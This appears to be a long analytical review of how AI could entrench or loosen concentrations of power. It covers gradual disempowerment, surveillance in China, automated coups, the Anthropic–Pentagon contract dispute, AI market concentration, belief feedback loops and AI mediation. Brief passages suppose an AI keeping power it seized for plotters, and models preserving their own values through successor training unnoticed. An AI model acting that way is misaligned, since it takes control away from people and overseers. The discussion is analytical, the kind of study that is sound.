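Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways people keep governments responsive. One is deliberate, such as voting. The other is the state's dependence on human labour, which affects even dictators. A government needs citizens who pay their taxes without constant coercion, and police, who might refuse to fire on their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it. Their examples are South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

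*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that AGI could remove the economic reasons the rich have for sharing wealth and power. European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some of both to prevent strikes and riots, which endangered them and stopped their factories. They also profited from healthy, educated workers. Even feudal lords needed stewards, clerks, blacksmiths and peasants. The owners of AGI and capable robots might need none of these people, and would then have no material reason to keep paying for public schools or pensions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad.

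An example with invented numbers shows how this leverage works. Suppose protesters demand reforms that would cost a ruler 25. If he refuses, they will strike, which would lose him 20 in revenue, and they will have a 10% chance of overthrowing him. He values staying in power at 100, so his expected loss from refusing is 30 (20 plus 10% of 100), and he gives in. Now suppose AI does three-quarters of the work. A strike would lose him only 5, so his expected loss from refusing falls to 15, and he turns the protesters down. If loyal AI police also cut the chance of overthrow to 2%, his expected loss falls to 7, and he will reject any demand that would cost him more than 7.

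### Taxes and welfare

Mass unemployment would cut income tax revenue just as more people needed welfare. Carvalho expects that governments would then tax AI companies and capital, and that the companies would gain a say in how governments spend the money. Countries without AI companies of their own would be worse off, because a foreign company can hold its patents and software in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiaries so much for using them that the subsidiaries report little profit. In Carvalho's extreme case, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer hires anyone or sells anything, so there are no transactions to tax.

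That case is unlikely. The estate would still need computer chips, and Carvalho himself notes that one Taiwanese company makes 92% of the most advanced processors and that only one company, which is Dutch, builds the machines that print them. Governments can also tax property, and a data centre is hard to hide. More plausibly, states would come to depend on a few companies instead of millions of workers.

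Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar resources. These states need less from their citizens and can spend the money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so this kind of revenue doesn't always destroy democracy. The effect may depend largely on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives.

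A basic income for everyone could prevent poverty without restoring people's leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the government would then have economic power over its citizens, whereas citizens used to have economic power over the government. Pensioners are a counterexample, because their votes protect them even though they can't strike. Carvalho thinks no American government could abolish their pensions, because of the political consequences. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and people still count the votes and enforce the results. If nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, they would have fewer allies with any power of their own.

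### Policing and protest in China

Some governments already use AI for political control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether facial recognition helped local governments in China prevent unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, and searched about 3 million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by the police and other security agencies.

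When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the level of a province) rose by one standard deviation, local government purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because the places with the most unrest bought the most, it was hard to measure whether the technology worked.

Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police can't control. Certain weather conditions make local unrest more likely when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. In prefectures that had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, this effect was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in AI and surveillance cameras together reduced it by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably reflects policing and not just competent local government.

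The effect applies only to the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather, so it is smaller than it sounds. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with at most about 0.15 fewer incidents per quarter, compared with a mean of 2.4. The main result is also only borderline significant, and the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

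The study also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition technology, and that more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Companies that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. Repression therefore helped to pay for better AI, which could make repression easier. Current AI can also read and summarise what people write, so a government could probably do more with it than with the facial recognition of the 2010s, though protesters have had time to adapt.

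### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control of their governments even if nobody tried to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a series of changes that each seem sensible. A ministry replaces its clerks with AI, which costs less and doesn't take bribes. An army automates because its rivals are doing so. Legislators ask AI to draft their bills, and later to explain existing law. Crime and corruption might fall, and elections would continue. But voters and politicians would understand less of what the state was doing, and the state would need their cooperation less. Aligning every AI system wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since each system could be doing just what its users asked.

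This could end in two ways. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but have almost no say in what civilisation does with its resources. That could be a lock-in without extinction. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to survive, which could lead to extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that there was an additional 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AGI and dying out as a result. Someone who worries mainly about gradual disempowerment may therefore still expect most existential catastrophes to end in extinction.

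Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that kept people in charge by law would fall behind countries that didn't, so such laws would mostly delay the loss of human control unless governments coordinated. Competition between states used to help ordinary people, because governments that needed large armies and skilled workers had to treat their people better. With AI, the same competition could reward governments for replacing those soldiers and workers.

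This pressure is stronger if the cost of human control grows over time. If a country spends 2% of its output on keeping human judges, ministers and commanders, it stays 2% poorer than its rivals, which it can probably afford. But if human control lowers its growth from 10% a year to 9%, its economy will be 37% smaller than theirs after 50 years. Requiring a human judge at criminal trials probably has a fairly stable cost, while requiring human approval at every step of weapons research could slow a country down year after year.

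*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption behind such scenarios, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. There is good reason to doubt this. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so companies that replaced their workers could lose many of their customers. Mass unemployment might also bring down governments while voters and strikers still had some leverage. That would give people a chance to change course, although a frightened government might instead buy more AI police.

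### Seizing power with fewer people

A small group could also take power deliberately. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a force of right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and declared a new German government. They couldn't run the country because officials refused to carry out their orders and workers held a general strike. The coup collapsed within days.

With capable enough AI, a group might not need other people's cooperation to seize and hold power. Automated forces could replace soldiers who might disobey, and AI officials could replace civil servants who wouldn't serve an illegal government. AI workers could keep the economy running through a strike. The group would also need fewer human experts and accomplices, any of whom might warn the public. The group could be politicians already in office, military commanders or the heads of an AI company.

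Replacing all these people would take time, because armies, ports and power stations need machines that can do physical work. If a country had a million suitable robots and doubled that number every year, it would take almost seven years to reach the 100 million it needed. Soldiers and workers could still refuse orders in the meantime. But holding on to power might take far fewer robots than replacing the whole workforce, so people could lose their leverage over the government before they lost their jobs.

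Rivals could also keep one group from taking power. Carvalho thinks AGI might be cheap, and that this became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that was inexpensive to build. Many companies and countries would then have similar systems, and no single group could easily overpower the others. Cheap AI still wouldn't give workers their leverage back, because Carvalho's argument about elites no longer needing the population applies whether a few companies own AI or thousands do.

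The owners of AI may not act together either, and the history of southern landowners suggests that an elite has to be cohesive to keep control. A rich investor has good reason to fear a rival with a private army, and therefore to support courts that could restrain that rival. But owners who protect themselves from each other don't necessarily protect anyone else. The English barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 won rights mainly for themselves and other free men, and the many unfree peasants gained little.

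Plotters would also have to trust their AI. They couldn't easily use people to check on it, since their plan would depend on not needing people who might refuse. If the AI's goals differed from theirs, it could keep the power it had seized for them, turning a human coup into an AI takeover.

AI systems could be a safeguard against the concentration of power if developers trained them to obey the law and not just whoever gives the orders. Someone would then have to decide which orders a system should refuse, and American courts are already hearing a dispute over who should decide.

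### Who may limit military AI

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused such a term in February. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

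One democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove politicians but not the executives of a private company, and a company that could veto military decisions would have a great deal of power over national defence. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Anthropic argues that the government should not be able to punish a supplier for refusing its terms. In a petition described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the Secretary now has "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile. Relying on the law alone is also a problem. Legislators wrote much of it before AI could watch a whole population or select targets, so "any lawful use" may permit things they never considered.

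In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government on a separate designation, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

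A company that refuses to supply its AI is in some ways like a soldier who refuses an order, but it is easier to replace. An army can't dismiss all its soldiers at once, whereas the Pentagon can do without one supplier as long as others accept its terms. A company's limits also last only as long as its managers want them to, and managers who controlled the most capable AI might themselves be a threat. It would be safer to divide the authority, with legislators setting limits, companies building them into the models and courts settling disputes. This depends on judges being able to rule against the government and officials obeying them, as is still the case in the United States.

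### Decades or for ever

A regime that AI made harder to overthrow would still not be permanent, because some causes of collapse would remain. Among autocracies since 1946, the median unbroken period of autocracy was 28 years. If AI reduced the rate at which autocracies end by a quarter, as facial recognition did with weather-driven unrest in China, the median would rise to about 37 years. If AI reduced the rate by 90%, the median would be 280 years, and if the rate then stayed constant, about one such period in 1,000 would last at least 2,800 years.

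A dictatorship with AI police but powerful neighbours is more likely to last for decades or centuries than forever. Permanent rule becomes a serious possibility if one regime, or a group of cooperating regimes, controls the whole world and has AI enforcers that keep its goals fixed.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit this pattern, because people could stay powerless while one regime replaced another. If one AI-run state defeated another, the winner would have no more need for people than the loser did. People would regain influence only if they became useful again or if whoever held power chose to share it. Past exit rates are a poor guide to how often that would happen, because every ruler so far has depended on human labour. In Carvalho's worst case, robots serve a tiny elite and everyone else is dead. Humanity would not be extinct, so this would still count as a lock-in without extinction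 if the elite's descendants never built anything better.

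## Whether AI markets and AI-shaped beliefs lock themselves in

Rival companies and countries can stop one group from using AI to take power, but the AI industry could shrink to one or two companies if every success made the next one easier. In Arthur's model, however, a newcomer with a good enough product can still win if the advantages of being ahead level off. Beliefs could lock in through a similar feedback loop, because people increasingly learn from AI models trained on what people wrote.

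### Four ways a lead could feed itself

A better model earns more money, which pays for more computing power to train the next one. Customers heavily reward even modest advantages. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, analysed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major AI company. They estimate that a capability advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's market share by about 15.

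Returns to spending on computing power still seem to be rising, but for several companies at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, the faster-growing company could start with half its rival's computing budget and overtake it in about two and a half years. The leading AI developers also have not bought up all the chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

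User data could also help a leading AI company stay ahead. The company learns from conversations what people ask for and which answers they correct, and rivals can't buy that record. But each addition of similar data usually helps less than the last. If a company asks 10,000 users which of two answers they prefer, its margin of error is about one percentage point. Asking a million users would cut that to a tenth of a point, which would rarely change a decision. Data on rare or new tasks could stay valuable for longer.

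Customers also invest in the products they use. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists saved conversations, coding tools connected to a business's own systems, access permissions, and prompts and tests tuned to one model. Most of these switching costs don't grow when other customers join. The main exception is third-party software, whose makers have a reason to support the most popular products first. So this feedback mostly levels off, and it helps a company keep its customers without making it much harder for rivals to win new ones.

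AI that speeds up AI research could be more dangerous, because a company can use its best model for research before anyone else has access to it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after automating AI research, companies could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. The AI researchers' discoveries could then speed up progress without new hardware.

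Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual models of this loop leave out a limit. Extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results, and some experiments have to wait for earlier ones. If the tools for coordinating research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress keeps accelerating. If they improve more slowly, progress accelerates less, or growth settles at a higher rate. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied which is more likely.

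The answer affects how much a lead is worth. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another on the same path, and AI then makes its research ten times faster. In the three months before the follower speeds up too, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. That might be enough to shut the follower out. But if progress then hits a ceiling, the follower reaches it three months after the leader. Trammell also points out that AIs doing research presumably won't leave to start rival companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

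### How often customers switch

Switching models is unusually easy on OpenRouter, because a buyer only has to change the model's name in its software. Taboga estimated how much of the traffic, measured in tokens, went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, and a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word.

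| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion tokens | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Nearly all of the fall came within six months. Even so, the four companies' traffic grew almost fortyfold over the whole period, and they probably kept a larger share of revenue than of tokens. Research that Taboga cites found that closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in mid-2025, and open ones $0.23. At those prices, 23% of the tokens would have brought in about 70% of the revenue if all the other traffic had gone to open models.

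Individual models lose their position much faster than companies do. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period, and that about 4% of it is left after a year. Roughly four-fifths of the lost share goes to rivals' newer models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks, after Anthropic released its successor and rivals released comparable models. The capability a company carries over from one model to the next lasts longer, but it still loses about 40–50% of its value a year, so a leader that stopped improving would fall behind fairly quickly.

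Loyalty also depends on what people use a model for. In programming, a leading model's share halves in about nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, perhaps because people get attached to a particular character, and in translation the share doesn't shrink.

Many customers can try another AI company while staying with their current one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, and that new models gain most of their early users within weeks.

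Customers do seem to respond to price. After adjusting for capability and other features, Zhang and colleagues find that a 10% lower price goes with about a 7% larger market share. They warn that the true effect may be larger if expensive models have advantages that their data don't capture. *State of AI* (2026) reports that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, but this is a simple comparison across models, and cheaper models are often less capable.

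All this evidence comes from customers who find it easy to switch. The OpenRouter data leave out large businesses with negotiated contracts and people who use a company's own chatbot. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have tested a model inside their own systems to move more slowly. The market can also be concentrated while its leaders keep changing. In a typical week, the ten biggest models earned 88% of paid revenue.

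### Cheap models and copied ones

A newcomer also benefits from how fast AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest, at about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score, and the rate slows to about fivefold a year two years later.

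Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhang and colleagues' quality-adjusted index of OpenRouter prices falls by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while many customers pay extra for reliability or other qualities. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors may also be covering some of the cost.

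Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are better evidence than falling prices that rivals can catch up, because cheaper access to last year's best model doesn't by itself help anyone build next year's. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a much larger model whose weights it planned to publish, and K3 ranked third on a widely used index of capability. However, Taboga reports that Moonshot soon had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't meet demand, so a company can match the leaders' models and still lack the computing power to serve their customers.

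Some rivals may have caught up by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3.

Taboga doubts that distillation can copy everything. A model that imitates another learns what the original does in situations the original reaches, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. If an imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it makes at least one in 10% of ten-step tasks and in 63% of 100-step tasks. Developers also hide much of their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. So distillation probably erodes a leader's advantage more on short questions than on long projects,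 and much of the money in AI may come from long projects.

So far, AI looks more like the version of Arthur's model in which the benefits level off than the one in which they grow forever. Automated research is the feedback most likely to change that, but we can't tell from customers' past behaviour whether it will.

### How models and people could narrow each other's beliefs

Competition between AI companies doesn't guarantee variety in their models' answers. Companies train on much of the same public text, and distillation could make their models more alike. Even customers who switch freely between companies might then get much the same opinions from all of them.

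*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI models could narrow what people believe. Models learn opinions from what people write and which answers they prefer. People treat the models as an independent source, adopt some of those opinions and repeat them, and the next models learn from the result. Everyone becomes more confident without any new evidence.

In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate the same unknown quantity, and each keeps taking imperfect measurements. The AI gives every person's belief a weight of λ₁, and every person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. The people don't talk to each other, and they don't realise that the AI's belief already contains theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. Each time a belief travels from the people to the AI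 and back, its weight changes by a factor of

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the factor is 0.64. Each echo is weaker than the last, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If both weights are 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and after 20 round trips an echo has almost 1,500 times its original weight. New measurements accumulate steadily while the echoes multiply, so early errors overwhelm everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group always reaches the truth when the factor is 1 or less, and never when it is above 1.

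The threshold looks low, since 100 people cross it if each gives the AI's opinion slightly more than 10% of the weight they give their own, and the AI does the same with theirs. It may be harder to cross in practice because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Their proof also doesn't show that the final belief is far from the truth. If 100 people make independent errors, most of the errors cancel, and the group gets stuck close to the right answer. The loop is more worrying when most people start with the same prejudice, or when they disagree about values, which no measurement can settle.

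### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an expert, which read everyone's opinions, summarised them and sent the summary back. In each of eight runs, opinions on all four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, moved towards one extreme and stayed there.

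The simulation is weak evidence about real people. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new facts that might have changed their minds. Every participant was also the same model, so their opinions may have converged partly because they all responded to an argument in the same way.

The study's evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches, and measured how widely the ideas were spread across it. They focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

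Among users of GPT-4, the variety of these ideas fell over the year, as the hypothesis predicts, but among users of GPT-3.5-turbo it rose. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant.

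Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops happened. Something else may have changed around the same dates. The data also record what people typed rather than what they believed. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly to draft political speeches will mention fewer ideas without changing their opinions. Reviews of whether social media recommendations create echo chambers still haven't reached a firm conclusion, which is another reason for caution.

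### How alike the models are

The loop would be stronger if all the popular models gave similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to open-ended requests, both from the same model and from different models, and reported that they were strikingly similar. It counted answers as converging if they scored above 0.8 on a similarity measure. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time produced variations on two ideas.

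*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes much of this. It finds no such split of the metaphors into two groups. It also objects that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, since these are bound to be less alike. Even among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20–32% had similarity scores above 0.8. The original study's answers scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the sameness may be real. But changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, which suggests that users can get more variety from existing models.

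Trammell worries more about copies of a single model, because their biases are highly correlated. He thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams, if they invest in it.

### Whether developers can still change the values

For now, AI companies can and do change the values they train for. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the revision reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also added defaults on supporting human agency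 and dropped much of the detailed style advice. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced an earlier revision that explicitly embraced intellectual freedom.

These revisions show that OpenAI can edit its rules, but not that it would abandon a basic value if that value turned out to be wrong. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in both philosophy and practice. OpenAI also sets the limits on how its customers can adjust a model. People outside the company can argue for a change or go to a competitor, but they can't make the change themselves.

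New rules affect behaviour only once a company trains models to follow them. It helps that companies replace models often. Developers typically stop offering a model after about 16 months, according to Zhang and colleagues, so one model's bad values will probably be gone within a year or two unless its successor inherits them. Developers can't recall published weights, though anyone with a copy can retrain it.

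Revising AI models' values would become much harder if companies left the training of new models to existing ones. A model disposed to preserve its values could pass them on, and developers who no longer understood the training might not notice. Public demand for revision could also fade, because fewer people would see anything to correct if they had learned their own values from the models. Those who asked a model for advice might get advice based on the same values.

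Customers could resist changes too. Once hospitals, courts and armies had built their procedures around a model's behaviour, they would have to retest all those procedures if its values changed. The old railways had a similar problem, since each new part had to fit the existing ones. If one company had also gained a lasting lead, customers could not switch to a rival that trained its models differently.

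Developers could check for some of these problems before they became serious. For example, a company could regularly take a copy of its newest model, train it to follow a rule that contradicts an important old one, and measure how much its behaviour changes. The test would have to include situations that gave the model no sign that anyone was watching.

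## How AI could loosen entrenchment

Old arrangements have usually lasted because leaving them took too much money or effort, the people who wanted to leave couldn't organise, or someone powerful profited from keeping them. AI could weaken all three causes. It already does much of the work of replacing old software, and experiments suggest that it can help people who disagree find common ground.

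### The cost of switching

Software is a good place to measure switching costs, because companies often keep programs for decades after better tools appear. COBOL, a programming language from 1959, supports more than 40% of online banking systems, according to an IBM figure in OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*.

AI can now do much of the work of rewriting software. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025) describes 39 migrations over twelve months, in which AI wrote about 74% of the 595 code changes. Developers estimated that AI halved the time they spent on the migrations. The French AI company Mistral reports in *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* that it moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++, a newer language, for a European energy operator. The old program had no tests, so Mistral built a system to check that both versions produced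 the same numbers.

Those are companies' accounts of their own successes. The financial data company Bloomberg also counted the changes that were not adopted. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns in which AI proposed changes and the teams that owned the software decided whether to accept them.

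| | C++ projects | Python packages |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision after at least two months | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The engineers themselves estimated that the 729 accepted changes saved well over a thousand days of work. But most proposals got no answer. The owners still had to review, test and deploy each change, while the benefit was distant and spread across the company. Britain's coal wagons survived for a similar reason. Owners accepted the C++ changes more than three times as often, probably in part because Bloomberg could test those properly before sending them. Corchero and colleagues doubt that better AI-written changes would have raised these figures much.

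The figures understate the effect, though. In 34 of the 51 cases where owners rejected a Python change, they later made the move themselves, and in 14 of those 34 they reused most of the AI's work. Companies like Google also have less trouble getting changes accepted, because they keep their code in one shared repository where a single change can update every affected program.

AI that translates between standards could let people leave a dominant standard one at a time. In Arthur's example, suppose the bonus from other users levels off at 10. Someone who naturally prefers B then gets 18 from the dominant technology, A. Switching to B would give that person 10, plus whatever part of A's bonus translation preserves, so they gain only if it preserves more than 80%. If the bonus never levels off and A has 1,000 users, the threshold rises to 98%. A slight improvement in a fairly good translator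 may therefore raise the number of people who gain by switching from nobody to everyone who prefers B.

Retraining is harder to speed up. AI can't do a typist's hundred hours of practice for her, although she may no longer need the skill if she can dictate.

### Finding an agreement and keeping it

Some arrangements survive even though nearly everyone would gain by leaving together. Suppose that each of 100 firms would gain 10 by moving to a new standard along with at least 79 others, but lose 5 by moving alone. A pledge that takes effect only when 80 firms have signed ensures that no signatory moves alone. The hard part is settling the terms, because any of the 4,950 pairs of firms might disagree. AI negotiators could make this much easier.

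The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One AI model drafts a set of statements, for example 32, that the group might endorse.
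3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. Members criticise the winning statement, the system revises it, and they vote again.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. In experiments published in 2024, participants endorsed the AI's statements more than human mediators' statements, and discussion left the groups less divided. The researchers replicated the findings with a representative sample of the British population. The advantage over human mediators was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, where 50% would mean no difference. Speed may matter more, because the AI wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

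Agreements also depend on how the losers react. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people on questions such as raising the minimum wage. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences, and some participants could then explore a map of others' views and listen to recordings of their stories. Everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the map considered the process more legitimate and understood other people better, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with them. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier trial in which AI suggestions on how to word messages improved divisive political conversations without changing anyone's position on policy.

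Nobody in these experiments had to give up land, income or office. A southern landowner could have endorsed a well-written statement about fair wages and gone on paying low ones. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues for such tools but acknowledges that the evidence shows they can work in carefully designed settings, not that they already work reliably elsewhere.

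Human attention is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up mediation, but participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which would save time. But Enríquez and colleagues argue that the benefits of deliberation come from people doing the reasoning themselves.

The parties then have to keep their agreement. Suppose a party gains 3 units a month by cheating and loses 20 once the others find out. Cheating leaves it better off if discovery takes a year, but worse off if discovery takes a month. AI that checks accounts, satellite images or computer logs could help the others find out sooner.

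### Cheap expertise

Incumbents can usually afford better lawyers, accountants and strategists than their challengers. Suppose AI cuts the price of an hour of legal work from $300 to $3. A tenants' group with $3,000 can then buy 1,000 hours instead of ten, and a landlord with $300,000 can buy 100,000 instead of 1,000. The landlord still has a hundred times as many hours, but if a thorough case takes 500, the tenants can now make one, and most of the landlord's extra hours add little to its case.

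New technology has also weakened ruling groups by reducing their income. After 1870, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain. Wheat prices roughly halved by the mid-1890s, which cut the rents that supported the landed aristocracy. German landowners faced the same competition, but they were strong enough to win a tariff against it in 1879. A new technology may therefore do little to weaken an elite that can still control how people use it.

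### Incumbents can use it too

The pledge that helps firms change standards works less well when people have to pay for something that everyone will share. In Acemoglu and Robinson's example, each of the 1,000 workers would prefer to let the others pay for a campaign. A pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs would prevent this, but a single missing signature would void it. If each worker has a 99.9% chance of signing, all 1,000 sign only 37% of the time, whereas ten equally reliable landowners all sign 99% of the time. AI could help the workers by chasing missing signatures, but the landowners start with a large advantage. A government could also use AI to read the workers' messages, then arrest the organisers.

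Mediators bring a similar risk. Tessler and colleagues note that designers can adjust the Habermas Machine's voting rule to amplify minority views. A government running the machine could just as easily suppress them. Bias can also arise by accident, and Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries systematically under-represented minority opinions. The tool Fulay and colleagues built, which reconciles losers to fair decisions, might also reconcile them to unfair ones.

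Upheaval can also strengthen incumbents. After Sadat's assassination in 1981, Egypt's government declared a state of emergency, which let it hold people without charge, and kept it in force until 2012. A severe AI-enabled cyberattack or sudden mass unemployment could give a government a reason to take similar powers, and AI would make those powers easier to use.

### Slow institutions

Institutions may change slowly whatever AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. For example, even if AI designs new drugs rapidly, clinical trials still take years. The Bloomberg results fit their view, since writing the changes was no longer the main obstacle.

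Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability but want them seriously reformed. They argue that slowing change can allow time to shape a technology, but that it holds society back when protecting the status quo becomes the goal. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice. Such a ban would take away the tenants' 1,000 hours, whatever AI costs.

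Slow adoption gives regulators more time to fix new mistakes before they spread widely. Suppose regulators need five years to notice and fix a bad system. If the system spreads evenly over 20 years, it will have reached a quarter of its eventual users by then. If it spreads in two years, everyone will already have it and will have built other things around it. But slow adoption doesn't help people who already live under a bad arrangement.

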